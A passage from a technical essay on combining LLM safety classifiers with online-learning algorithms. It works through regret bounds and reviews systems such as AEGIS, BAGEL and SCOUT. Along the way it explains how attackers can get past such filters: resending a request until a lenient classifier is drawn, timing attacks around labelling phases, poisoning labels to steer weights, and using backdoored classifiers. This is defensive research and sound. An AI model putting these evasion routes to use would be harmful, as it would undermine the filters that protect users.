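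The provider has all four verdicts on every labelled request, but there is a reason to learn only from the classifier in charge. Attackers chose those requests in response to that classifier, so the other three verdicts may not show how the other classifiers would perform if they were in charge. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) proves that even with full labels, an opponent with a memory of two can force regret of order T^(2/3) if the losses can drift over time. For a million requests, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

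Full labels do help against a weaker opponent, which fixes the requests in advance and adds a loss of 1 each time the combiner changes classifier. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) points to two algorithms that keep regret to order √(T ln K) in this case. One of them, the Shrinking Dartboard, keeps the current classifier after each label with probability exp(−η × that classifier's loss) and otherwise draws again from the updated shares. In any round, each classifier has the same overall chance of being in charge as under exponential weights, but changes are rare. With η = 0.033 and a best classifier that makes 100 errors, the algorithm draws again at most about five times in 10,000 requests.

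Switching costs are harder to control if the combiner receives only the loss of the classifier it followed. Gan (2026) proved in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* that the best achievable rate in this setting is K^(1/3) T^(2/3) divided by a slowly growing logarithmic factor. Following one classifier throughout each block, as in the method above, doesn't quite achieve this rate.

Slow switching creates a new risk in a filter. An attacker who works out which classifier is in use has until the next draw to send requests that it misses. The Shrinking Dartboard's guarantee assumes requests don't depend on earlier draws, so it doesn't cover this attack.

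An attacker's own learning can make the problem easier. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) first construct an opponent against which a player cannot have both low ordinary regret and low policy regret. Repeating the same choice earns 0.5 per round, the best available in the long run. Switching earns 1 once, then nothing until the player makes the same choice twice in a row. A player who never switches has an ordinary regret of 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, despite playing as well as possible.

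They then show that this conflict disappears if both sides use stable no-regret algorithms, meaning that a few recent moves have little effect on the next one. Exponential weights is stable, but an attacker who adopts a new method after a single success is not. The result therefore fits a large population of slowly adapting attackers better than one determined person.

### A limit on the loss itself

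Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, bound the combiner's average loss directly, which avoids the question of what attackers would otherwise have done. They treat the interaction as a repeated zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the combiner loses. The game's value, V, is the lowest average loss that a fixed mix of classifiers can guarantee against every available attack.

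For the two attack families above, suppose the provider follows A with probability q and B otherwise. The miss rates are then

- family 1: 0.1q + 0.7(1 − q)
- family 2: 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)

Both attack families succeed 45% of the time when q = 5/12, and any other q raises one family's success rate above 45%. An attacker who sends each family half the time succeeds 45% of the time whatever q is, so V = 0.45.

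Exponential weights, tuned for T rounds, has an average loss of at most

V + √(ln K / (2T))

The mix with q = 5/12 misses at most 45% of attacks on average, whichever attacks arrive. Its loss is a weighted average of A's and B's losses, so at least one of the two classifiers has a loss no higher than the mix's. The combiner's loss exceeds the better classifier's by at most the regret bound. This argument holds however the attackers react, and the combiner doesn't need to know the miss rates in advance.

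If we count only labelled attacks as rounds, the limit on missed attacks is 45.6% after 10,000 attacks and 50.9% after 100. (Freund and Schapire's original constant is looser and gives 57.5% after 100.) These limits are better than the 70% that B alone would miss against attackers who adapt, but a filter that misses 45% of attacks is still poor.

The provider can lower V by adding better experts. If A and B err independently, the rule "block if A or B fires" misses 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of family 1 and 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of family 2. Adding this rule to the pool lowers V from 0.45 to 0.16. After 100 labelled attacks, the limit with all three experts is 23.4%.

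The calculation also has to include false alarms, or a rule that blocks everything would always come out best. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack and each classifier blocks 0.5% of benign requests. For each attack, the OR rule then adds up to five false alarms and prevents 0.29 misses compared with the best mix of A and B, so it is worth using if one miss is worse than about 17 false alarms.

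The value covers only the attacks in the table. If attackers find a third family that A and B each miss 90% of the time, even the OR rule misses at least 80% of those attacks. The guarantee still holds, but the new value is so much higher that the guarantee is no longer useful.

Miss rates measured on a fixed set of attacks are often lower than the miss rates against an attacker who adapts. The evidence comes from tests of defences against prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model reads. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences that stopped most fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

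A classifier's strength also depends on the attack. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the separate classifier cut attack success to 3% for one kind of attack, but a different kind succeeded 19% of the time with one thirtieth of the search budget. A provider filling in a table like the one above should therefore use the worst rate it has measured for each classifier, and expect attackers to find a worse one.

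### Two classifiers can miss the same attacks

The figures of 7% and 16% assume that A's misses are unrelated to B's. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, and p₁ and p₂ are their miss rates on the same attacks, the OR rule misses

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A correlation of only 0.2 raises the OR rule's miss rates to 9.7% and 19.2%. The better classifier for each family misses 10% and 20% alone, so the correlation removes most of the benefit of combining the classifiers' verdicts on a single family. The rule still does far better than random selection. It can never miss more of a family than the better classifier does, so the value is at most 0.20 whatever the correlation.

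Misses are correlated partly because some harmful requests are easier to get answered. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against an unprotected model, and the two runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. When they attacked each of seven safeguards separately, no pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation. Excluding pairs that included the separate classifier, differences in how easily the unprotected model answered each request explained 71% of the association between safeguards. The same harmful requests are therefore vulnerable under different safeguards, although the exact prompts that succeed may differ.

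Classifiers built from large language models may also share errors because the underlying models do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting providers can overstate a system's diversity.

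Both papers study general language models, so the 60% can't replace ρ in the formula. But they suggest that a provider should measure how often its classifiers miss the same attacks before relying on an OR rule. The provider should also include attacks aimed at both classifiers together, since some of these attacks got past both in Leong's tests.

### Repeated attempts against random selection

The guarantees for random selection limit the combiner's average loss, but an attacker who wants one dangerous answer needs only one miss. Suppose a lenient classifier holds 5% of the weight and would allow a certain harmful request, while all the others would block it. If the combiner draws a classifier afresh for each request, the attacker can keep sending the same text. The chance that 20 independent draws select the lenient classifier at least once is

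1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the combiner, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 90% after 45 attempts. The combiner's average loss still looks good, because it is expected to miss only one attempt in 20.

Fixed Share makes this harder to avoid because it is designed to keep some weight on classifiers that are doing badly. In the earlier example with a sharing rate of 0.0005, the worse classifier kept 3% of the weight. If that classifier allowed the request, an attacker would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

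A provider can deal with repeated attempts in several ways. The table gives the chance that the harmful request gets through at least once.

| Decision rule | One account, 20 attempts | 20 accounts, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|
| New draw for every request | 64% | 64% |
| One draw per account | 5% | 64% |
| New draw for every request, account suspended after three blocks | 14% | 64% |
| Fixed weighted score | 0% | 0% |

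If the system draws a classifier once per account, an attacker gains nothing by resending the same request. But 5% of accounts get the lenient classifier for every request, and an attacker who finds such an account can keep using it. Redrawing every month would end that access, but each account would then have a 46% chance of getting the lenient classifier at least once in a year's 12 draws.

Assigning classifiers by account does let the provider see how attackers respond to each classifier, as long as the attackers don't share results or switch between accounts. Each account faces the same classifier throughout, which is the comparison used in policy regret.

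Limits on repeated attempts help with any decision rule, but they also affect benign users. If false alarms are independent and occur on 1% of benign requests, about 8% of users who send 100 benign requests will have at least three blocked. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, the share falls to about 0.015%. The biologists in the earlier example had a 12% false alarm rate, so they would average three blocks per 25 requests. For groups like this, the third block should lead to manual review instead of automatic suspension.

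With a fixed weighted score, the system blocks a request when the classifiers' weighted average score passes a threshold, so the same request gets the same decision until the weights change. In the example, the classifiers that would block hold 95% of the weight, and if their scores are high enough, the lenient classifier can't change the outcome.

A fixed score is weak against an attacker who changes the wording a little at a time and learns from each response. In the worst case, it can also make about twice as many errors as the best classifier, as a weighted vote can. The fixed score is still the better choice for most filters, because random selection lets an attacker succeed without changing the request. With a fixed score, limits on attempts slow the search for a wording that passes, although attackers can get around them by opening more accounts. The provider can still randomly choose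 which requests to label, since that doesn't affect whether a request gets through.

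## Can an attacker steer the weights?

An attacker who influences enough labelled requests can shift weight towards a classifier with a known weakness. The number needed can be small. Suppose a classifier holds 5% of the weight and η = 0.05. If it is right on 59 labelled requests that all the others get wrong, it will hold half the weight.

The theory bounds the total harm, even if some labels are false or one expert is hostile. But most defences also make the combiner slower to respond when a classifier really does get better or worse.

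### How many labels it takes

Each of those 59 rounds multiplies the classifier's odds (its share of the weight divided by the others' combined share) by exp(η). A classifier that starts with share p reaches half the weight after (1/η) ln((1 − p)/p) such rounds.

| Learning rate | From a 1% share | From 5% | From 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 460 | 295 | 110 |
| 0.05 | 92 | **59** | 22 |
| 0.2 | 23 | 15 | 6 |

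The last row uses the rate suggested earlier for tracking five abrupt changes, so a combiner that adapts quickly is also easy to steer. These figures assume a loss of 1 per error. If the errors are false alarms with a loss of 0.1, the attacker needs ten times as many of them.

An attacker can shift weight to one classifier even when every label is correct, by sending requests that it handles well and the others handle badly. Other users' requests move the weight back. Suppose the favoured classifier's average loss on ordinary requests is 0.02 higher than the others', and the attacker supplies 5% of the labelled requests. The classifier then gains an average advantage of 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.031 per labelled request, so it needs about 1,900 such requests to reach half the weight, including 95 from the attacker. In this example, an attacker who supplies less than about 2% of the labelled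 requests makes no progress.

A weight floor, such as the one in Fixed Share, helps both the attacker and the defender. In the earlier example without a floor, a classifier's share of the weight fell to 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and an attacker would need about 800 rounds at η = 0.05 to raise it to half. With a floor of 1%, the attacker would need at most 92 rounds. The floor also lets a good classifier recover sooner after an attacker has pushed its weight down.

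Limiting the number of labels per account works more directly. If the combiner counts at most five labels from each account, one account can raise a classifier's share from 5% to at most 6.3%. An attacker would need 12 accounts to raise it to 50%.

### An expert that lies on purpose

The attacker might also control one of the experts. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a forecaster that takes the weighted average of yes-or-no predictions from two experts, who start with equal weights. The forecaster's loss is the distance between that average and the true answer. The honest expert is right with probability μ in every round. The malicious expert knows the true answer and tries to maximize the forecaster's total loss.

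If the malicious expert has to plan all its predictions in advance, always lying is close to optimal. The forecaster's average loss then approaches 1 − μ, the honest expert's error rate. With μ = 0.9 and η = 0.05, the honest expert makes about 1,000 errors in 10,000 rounds, and the malicious expert adds only about 14 before its weight is negligible. Etesami and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is not very robust, because such a simple plan does almost as much harm as any other. The result seems more reassuring to me, since even the best plan adds very little loss per round.

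An expert that adapts can do more harm, because it can regain weight by telling the truth. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, analyse a simple strategy:

1. Lie until the honest expert is right, which lowers the liar's share from ρ to ρ′.
2. Tell the truth until the honest expert is wrong, which restores the share to ρ.
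3. Repeat.

The expert lies when its share is slightly higher and tells the truth when it is slightly lower, so it gains a little from each cycle. The forecaster's long-run average loss is 1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(ρ − ρ′). Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can raise the average above 1 − μ². With μ = 0.9, η = 0.05 and equal starting weights, the average loss is 10.1% and the upper bound is 19%.

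Etesami and colleagues show how to compute the best adaptive strategy. The liar's share depends only on how many more times it has been penalised than the honest expert, so the share has few possible values. An algorithm that works backwards from the last round can find the best choice for each value in a number of steps proportional to N³, where N is the number of rounds. In simulations with η = 1, this strategy's advantage over plans made in advance grew with N.

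### Why this doesn't contradict the regret bound

Bayraktar and colleagues conclude that the algorithm cannot resist a malicious expert. The ordinary regret bound still holds, though, and it limits the damage more tightly than their upper bound does at low learning rates. The honest expert's average loss is 1 − μ, so over T rounds the forecaster's is at most

1 − μ + (ln 2)/(ηT) + η/8

With the same values, that is about 1,076 errors in 10,000 rounds, compared with 1,900 from the 19% bound. For μ = 0.9, the 19% bound is better in the long run only if η is above 0.72.

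The extra loss per round persists because the learning rate η stays fixed as the number of rounds grows. If the provider tunes η for 10,000 rounds, the malicious expert can add at most 59 errors, and the extra loss per round shrinks towards zero in longer runs.

When the number of rounds is unknown, Bayraktar and colleagues propose a decreasing learning rate, ηₜ = √(8 ln 2 / t), and argue that it reduces the average loss to 1 − μ. This works if the combiner recomputes the weights from each expert's total loss at the current rate. The theorem they cite covers that version and guarantees that the forecaster makes at most about 1,118 errors in the example.

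However, the published update multiplies the existing weights by exp(−ηₜ × loss), so early losses keep their higher learning rate. This makes the forecaster vulnerable to an expert that predicts correctly for 8,100 rounds and then incorrectly for 1,900. The expert gains weight while the rate is high and loses it slowly once the rate is low, so it keeps most of the weight almost until the end, and the forecaster makes nearly 1,900 errors.

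### Can an ordinary classifier act like a liar?

A classifier can't mislead on purpose, but an attacker who knows its blind spots can get a similar result by first sending requests that it classifies correctly and then requests that it misses.

The malicious-expert model exaggerates this threat by allowing a malicious expert to be wrong about anybody's request, whereas an attacker controls only their own requests. But the model also assumes that the honest expert's accuracy never changes, while a real attacker can look for requests that the good classifiers miss too.

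A classifier with a hidden backdoor comes closest to the model. It could be accurate on all requests except those that contain a secret trigger. Its accuracy on other requests would justify a high weight, and reweighting would lower that weight only after reviewers had labelled enough of the triggered requests.

If the attacker can predict which requests reviewers will check, they can also use those requests to build up a classifier's weight and use the rest to exploit its blind spot.

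### False labels

Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, study an attacker who corrupts the feedback. Their example is a recommendation system in which malicious users distort the ratings, while the operator cares about how well it serves everyone else. The true losses come from a fixed distribution, and the best expert's average loss is lower than the second best's by a gap Δ. The attacker sees each round's true losses and can change what the combiner observes. The total corruption is

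C = Σₜ maxᵢ |observed loss − true loss|

With a loss of 1 per error, a false label adds 1 to C however many classifiers it affects.

For a fixed learning rate, the proof starts from a bound on regret measured by the observed losses: (ln K)/η plus η times the expected number of rounds in which the combiner follows an expert other than the best. Each of those rounds adds at least Δ to the true regret R, so there are at most R/Δ of them. Switching from observed to true losses adds at most 2C. Together these give

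R ≤ (ln K)/η + 2C + ηR/Δ

Setting η = Δ/2 makes the last term R/2, so R is at most 4(ln K)/Δ + 4C. Corruption therefore adds 4C to the regret bound, and this term isn't multiplied by the number of rounds or by 1/Δ. Some dependence on C is unavoidable, because if the attacker hides all differences between two experts for the first C rounds, the combiner can only guess which is better.

With four classifiers, a gap of 0.1 and 100 false labels, the bound is 455 errors, however long the run is. The ordinary bound plus 2C is lower for 10,000 labelled requests, at 283, but rises to 1,033 for a million. The first bound loses its advantage on long runs if false labels arrive at a constant rate, because C then grows with the number of requests. If 1% of the labels are false, C is 10,000 in a million requests.

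Amir and colleagues also prove that a falling learning rate, set without knowledge of C or Δ, gives a bound of the same order. The combiner again has to recompute the weights from total losses. This method is a form of follow the regularized leader, while multiplying the existing weights is a form of online mirror descent. The two are identical when the learning rate is fixed, but when it falls, corruption can cause mirror descent to have regret of order C/Δ.

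Suppose an attacker makes the better of two classifiers look wrong and the worse one look right for the first 100 rounds, and the true gap between them is 0.1. The better classifier catches up after about 1,100 rounds with recomputed weights and about 12,100 with mirror descent. In Amir and colleagues' simulations, mirror descent did better without corruption but much worse with it.

The form of the bound also depends on what the attacker corrupts. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) measures regret on the corrupted losses and proves a bound of order (ln K)/Δ + √(C (ln K)/Δ). Quadrupling the corruption C only doubles the second term. Corrupted losses are the right measure if the attacker tampers with the classifiers, because they then reflect errors the classifiers actually make. If the attacker falsifies labels instead, regret should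 be measured on the true losses, and it can grow in direct proportion to C.

All these results assume that the classifiers' true accuracy stays the same. A falling learning rate is a poor choice when the best classifier keeps changing.

### Vendors who want more weight

A provider might buy classifiers from several vendors and pay each vendor according to its classifier's weight. The vendors would then have a reason to adjust their classifiers' scores.

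*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) shows that an expert can lower its expected loss by misreporting its belief when the loss is the distance between the score and the correct answer. Suppose a vendor believes a request has a 30% chance of being harmful. Reporting 0.3 gives an expected loss of 0.42, while reporting 0 gives 0.30, so the vendor reports 0. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the provider should block this request, but the vendor's score indicates that it is safe.

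Squared error removes this incentive, because reporting honestly has an expected loss of 0.21 and reporting 0 still has 0.30. With the distance loss, Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that under mild conditions no algorithm can shrink the regret per round to zero when experts are selfish. Their best randomised method can have up to 2.62 times the best expert's loss in the long run.

*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) points out that experts probably care about their share of the weight, which also depends on the other experts' performance. Squared error then no longer makes honest reporting exactly optimal. Suppose four vendors have equal weights, three report 0, and the fourth believes the chance of harm is 50%. With η = 0.5 and an update that multiplies each weight by 1 − η × loss, the fourth vendor does best by reporting about 0.56.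 But this raises its expected share only from 29.71% to 29.76%, so the incentive to misreport is weak.

Freeman and colleagues remove it with a different update:

pᵢ(t+1) = pᵢ(t) × (1 − η × (expert i's loss − the weighted average loss))

The new share depends linearly on the expert's own loss, so if the loss is squared error, an honest report maximises the expert's expected share. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) uses the same principle. The regret bound is 2√(T ln K), which is 235 in the running case instead of 83. On American football forecasts, the method did about as well as a standard algorithm that does not ensure honesty, but exponential weights did better.

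This guarantee covers only a vendor's share in the next round. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first method with vanishing regret per round under which experts who care about any future round also do best by reporting honestly. For each past round, the method picks one expert at random and gives it a penalty point with a probability that rises with its loss. It then follows the expert with the fewest points. The regret grows roughly as √(TK) instead of √(T ln K), a small difference for four classifiers but a large one for thousands of rules.

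None of these methods stops a vendor who wants to cause harm, because they only reward honesty with more weight.

### What the defences cost

The combiner reacts the same way to evidence from an attacker and evidence from a real change, so making it harder to steer usually makes it slower to adapt.

| Defence | Effect on an attacker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower η from 0.05 to 0.01 | Going from 5% to half the weight takes 295 labels instead of 59 | A classifier that really is better also needs 295 |
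| Count at most five labels per account | Needs 12 accounts instead of one | If three accounts use a new attack, the only classifier that catches it rises from 5% to just 10% |
| Require two reviewers to agree on each label | Has to mislead both | With the same staff, labels arrive about half as fast |
| Hold each label for a day | Staff can look for coordinated accounts before the weights change | The worst-case regret bound rises from 83 to about 1,070 |
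| Draw from equal weights 4% of the time | Cannot push any of four classifiers below 1% of decisions | Up to 400 extra errors in 10,000 requests |

The last defence is a method that Freeman and colleagues use when the combiner sees only one expert's report. It usually adds far fewer than 400 errors. If the average classifier's error rate is three percentage points above the combiner's, it adds about 12. It also doesn't help an attacker raise a weak classifier's weight, because it changes the decisions without changing the stored weights.

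A provider can also record which account sent each labelled request. If it later finds that an account was trying to steer the weights, it can delete that account's labels and recompute the weights without them. This doesn't slow adaptation, but it can't reverse decisions the combiner has already made.

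## What has been built, and how does it compare with the alternatives?

NVIDIA researchers applied exponential weights to safety classifiers for language models in 2024. They showed that the weights move towards the better classifiers, but not that the combiner makes fewer errors than simpler methods. More evidence supports the alternatives, though the tests are often small and few involve attackers who adapt.

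### AEGIS

*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) uses a pool of three classifiers, all language models fine-tuned on 11,000 labelled conversations. Two start from Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and differ only in how they treat conversations that annotators marked "Needs Caution". The defensive version counts these as unsafe and the permissive version as safe. The third, also defensive, starts from NeMo 43B, a much larger general model. The table gives their F1 scores on three test sets, with the original Llama Guard for comparison.

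| Classifier | OpenAI moderation dataset | ToxicChat | NVIDIA's own test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, original | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Llama Guard, defensive | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Llama Guard, permissive | **0.77** | **0.68** | 0.76 |
| NeMo 43B, defensive | 0.71 | 0.66 | **0.89** |

The best classifier depends on the test set, so this pool is a reasonable one for reweighting. The best classifier probably varies partly because the datasets define "unsafe" differently. A combiner that shifts weight from the defensive to the permissive version of Llama Guard is mostly learning how strict the labeller is.

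The algorithm is ordinary exponential weights with random selection, and each expert starts with a weight of 1. Ghosh and colleagues set η = 0.05 and fed the combiner prompts from the OpenAI moderation dataset one at a time. If the stream contained all 1,680 prompts in their version and each error had a loss of 1, the regret bound is about 32 errors, close to the bound of 30 for the best η. They also suggest a rate that falls over time, √(8 ln K / t). Because their update multiplies the existing weights, early losses would then count for more than later ones, which is the weakness described earlier for malicious experts.

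The feedback came from GPT-4 as a judge rather than from the dataset's labels. On a separate test of 100 clearly harmful prompts, GPT-4 had caught 89%, while the three experts caught between 97% and 100%. GPT-4 may have been less reliable than the classifiers it was grading, in which case the combiner would favour whichever expert agreed with it most often. The dataset's labels could have shown whether GPT-4 was less reliable.

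Ghosh and colleagues plot the experts' weights over time but do not report how often the combiner itself misses or raises false alarms. The plain version settles on one expert early and, as they note, would be slow to switch if that expert got worse. Any gain on this stream would have been small, because a combiner that follows one expert at a time can do little better than its best expert, and the best one scored only 0.01 above the original Llama Guard.

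Ghosh and colleagues did not test the combiner on a stream of jailbreaks or against an attacker who adapts. They tested jailbreaks only on single classifiers. One set of 30 attacks fooled a fine-tuned Llama Guard a third of the time and never fooled the fine-tuned NeMo. They also did not compare the combiner with a fixed combination, such as a majority vote of the three, so the curves don't show whether learned weights work better than fixed ones.

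### A perturbation that works like weight sharing

A second version of AEGIS adds a "perturbation" to each weight after every update, with η tuned to 0.26:

wᵢ ← wᵢ exp(−η ℓᵢ) + exp(−exp(−1/η))

The text describes a random draw from the Gumbel distribution, but the last term of the printed formula is not random. It is the probability that a Gumbel draw falls below 1/η. This probability is about 0.98 when η = 0.26. The code may differ from the formula.

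Adding the same constant to every weight makes the shares more equal, as Fixed Share does. The sharing rate is about 50% in the first round, when each weight is 1, and falls as the weights grow.

An expert with error rate p loses on average a fraction 0.229p of its weight per round and gains 0.98, so its weight settles near 4.3/p. Experts with error rates of 10%, 20% and 40% have average weights of about 43, 21 and 11, or shares of roughly 57%, 29% and 14%. The sharing rate is then about 4%, which is 80 times the 0.0005 used earlier for abrupt breaks.

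In this example, the perturbed combiner's error rate is about 17%, compared with 10% for the best expert. Over 10,000 requests, it makes roughly 700 more errors than the best expert, while the plain version with η = 0.05 makes at most 84 more. But the perturbed version cuts an expert's weight to 7% of its earlier value after ten errors. This fast adjustment explains why Ghosh and colleagues found that this version does better when the experts' performance changes over time.

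Real Gumbel noise would not have had this effect. If the combiner adds a fresh Gumbel draw to the logarithm of each expert's weight and follows the expert with the largest sum, it picks each expert with exactly the same probability as exponential weights would.

### Labelling in phases

Running three large classifiers and labelling every request would cost too much, so Ghosh and colleagues propose alternating between two phases. In a short adaptation phase, every expert classifies each request, and every request gets a label. In a much longer compliance phase, only the best expert runs, and staff monitor its performance.

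The regret bound covers only the adaptation phases, when requests are labelled. Suppose each cycle has 100 labelled requests followed by 900 unlabelled ones. Over 10,000 requests, the bound limits regret to 23 errors on the 1,000 labelled requests, but nothing limits regret on the other 9,000. If a new attack arrives just after an adaptation phase ends, the chosen expert can miss it 900 times before the weights change. An attacker who works out the schedule can arrange this in every cycle.

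The same 1,000 labels would give a guarantee if the provider chose which requests to label at random. With three experts, the label-efficient method's bound would be about 234 errors over all 10,000 requests. The other experts would still only need to run on the labelled tenth.

### No successor so far

A search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no other system that learns how to weight safety classifiers for language models from a stream of labels. The closest match is *PB-OEL* (2025), a method for real-time safety assessment of data streams. It applies exponential weights to a pool of classifiers, works with partial labels and resets the weights at regular intervals, but it does not appear to deal with language models.

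Some recent systems adapt something other than the weights given to classifiers. Zhang (2025), in *A Real-Time, Self-Tuning Moderator Framework for Adversarial Prompt Detection*, adjusts weights on descriptions of suspicious behaviour, and *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) updates a model that rewrites prompts. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, use Hedge to weigh five kinds of trust in AI agents, but only in a numerical simulation. The two-stage filters that Cunningham and colleagues discuss save computation but do not learn weights for combining their stages.

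### Choosing the weights once

A provider can also fit the weights to a labelled sample and then keep them fixed. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested this for its public-service chatbots (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026, *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*). The test used 770 benign prompts, picked by hand from real traffic, and 159 machine-generated attacks. Five general-purpose models each scored every prompt.

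For every combination of judges, Le and colleagues searched a grid of weights and thresholds for the highest F1 score. They used five-fold cross-validation, choosing the weights on four fifths of the prompts, testing them on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until they had tested on every fifth.

| Judges combined | Combinations tried | Better than their best smaller combination | Highest F1 |
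|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | – | 0.880 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | **0.901** |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.899 |

Of the 25 mixtures, 18 did worse than the best single judge or smaller mixture they contained. A mixture can nearly match its best member by giving it almost all the weight, so these drops probably come from fitting the weights to too few attacks. Each fold had about 127 attacks for choosing the weights and 32 for testing them. The improvement from the best pair to the best three judges corresponds to only one or two more correct verdicts in 929, and the improvement from the best single judge to the best three corresponds to about six.

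Choosing a good classifier mattered far more than mixing classifiers. On the same prompts, the F1 scores of single classifiers ranged from 0.12 for a commercial guardrail to 0.87 for the best judge. GovTech runs a single fast judge in production, with an F1 of 0.84 and a delay of about 1.5 seconds. Le and colleagues recommend their best pair for labelling data offline, where speed matters less. A combiner could get its labels from such a pair.

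### Choosing a classifier for each request

Exponential weights gives each classifier one weight for all traffic. A router instead uses each request to predict which classifier will handle it best.

Suppose half of all attacks are of an old kind, which classifier A catches 90% of the time and classifier C catches 10% of the time, and half are of a new kind, for which these rates are reversed. Using either classifier alone catches 50% of attacks, and so does choosing between them at random, whatever the weights. A router that identifies the kind of attack correctly 90% of the time catches 82%. Blocking whenever A or C fires catches 91% if their misses are independent within each kind of attack, but it can raise up to twice as many false alarms.

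*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents BAGEL, a filter built from nine small classifiers of 86 million parameters each. The classifiers were fine-tuned from the same base model on different datasets of malicious prompts. For each request, BAGEL picks some of the classifiers at random and averages their scores. An optional router, a text classifier with 66 million parameters, replaces one of the random picks with the classifier it predicts will do best.

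| Classifiers used per request | F1, all random | F1, one chosen by the router |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.710 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.740 | **0.772** |
| 5 | 0.757 | 0.769 |
| 9 | 0.764 | 0.764 |

The router helps most when few classifiers run. Averaging scores also helps in this pool, where all nine classifiers together scored 0.764, compared with 0.710 for one drawn at random.

The F1 scores overstate how well the filter works, because about 80% of the test prompts were malicious and a filter that blocked everything would have scored 0.886. BAGEL, with the router and three classifiers, missed 32.5% of attacks and blocked 28.8% of benign prompts. Ordinary traffic would produce fewer false alarms, since at least 19% of the benign test prompts were written to resemble jailbreaks, but a live filter would still need a much stricter threshold.

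Hassan and colleagues also tested a new kind of attack. They trained a tenth classifier on examples of the attack and retrained the router to recognise it. When the router picked a single classifier, F1 on the new attack rose from 0.70 to 0.92. Most of this gain depends on the router, since a classifier picked uniformly at random would be the new one only one time in ten.

*Send a SCOUT First* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares global weights with routing more directly. Its system, SCOUT, detects prompt injection. For each request, SCOUT finds the most similar of 400 stored examples, checks how each detector did on them, and uses a small language model to predict which detectors to trust. If the trusted detectors disagree too much, SCOUT can call GPT-4o.

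The detectors in this pool have different strengths. One small classifier missed none of the attacks that target an agent's tools, while GPT-4o missed 21% of them. The small classifier missed 36% of hidden instructions, while GPT-4o missed 14%.

| Rule, on 255 attacks and 195 benign requests | Attacks missed | Benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 25.1% | 28.2% |
| Vote weighted by each detector's overall reliability | 25.1% | 28.2% |
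| GPT-4o on every request | 11.8% | **2.1%** |
| Vote, with GPT-4o for close calls | 9.0% | 6.7% |
| SCOUT | **6.3%** | 7.2% |

Weighting the votes by overall reliability made no difference. This is the best evidence that one set of weights for all traffic can be too crude, although these weights were fixed in advance rather than learned from a stream. Most of the improvement comes from consulting GPT-4o. Compared with a rule that can also consult GPT-4o, SCOUT's routing misses only seven fewer of the 255 attacks.

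Zhang and colleagues did not test attacks on the router, such as disguising one kind of attack as another. The attacks in the GovTech study targeted the chatbots, not the judges. Alotaibi and Ahmed did design their attacks with knowledge of the defence wherever their budget allowed, and they found no benefit from the pairs they attacked. Routing may therefore help less against determined attackers.

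A provider can get some of the benefit of routing by running a separate exponential-weights combiner for each topic. With ten equally common topics in the running case, the total bound rises from 83 errors to 263, because each combiner learns from only 1,000 labels. Separate combiners are worthwhile if choosing the best classifier for each topic prevents more than the 180 errors added to the bound.

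### Updating the classifiers

When every classifier in the pool misses an attack, no choice of weights will help. In one test, Llama Guard 8B caught 72% of plainly worded harmful prompts but only 12% after the testers disguised them.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, respond by updating the classifier after it meets unfamiliar prompts. Their classifier is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers x and measures the distance from x to the average safe and average unsafe training prompt:

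d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average and Σ describes how the training prompts vary, so differences count for more in directions where those prompts vary little. The system treats a prompt as unfamiliar if both distances exceed a limit. The 99th percentile of the training prompts worked best as the limit. The system then trains a small set of extra parameters on the unfamiliar prompt without changing the original ones.

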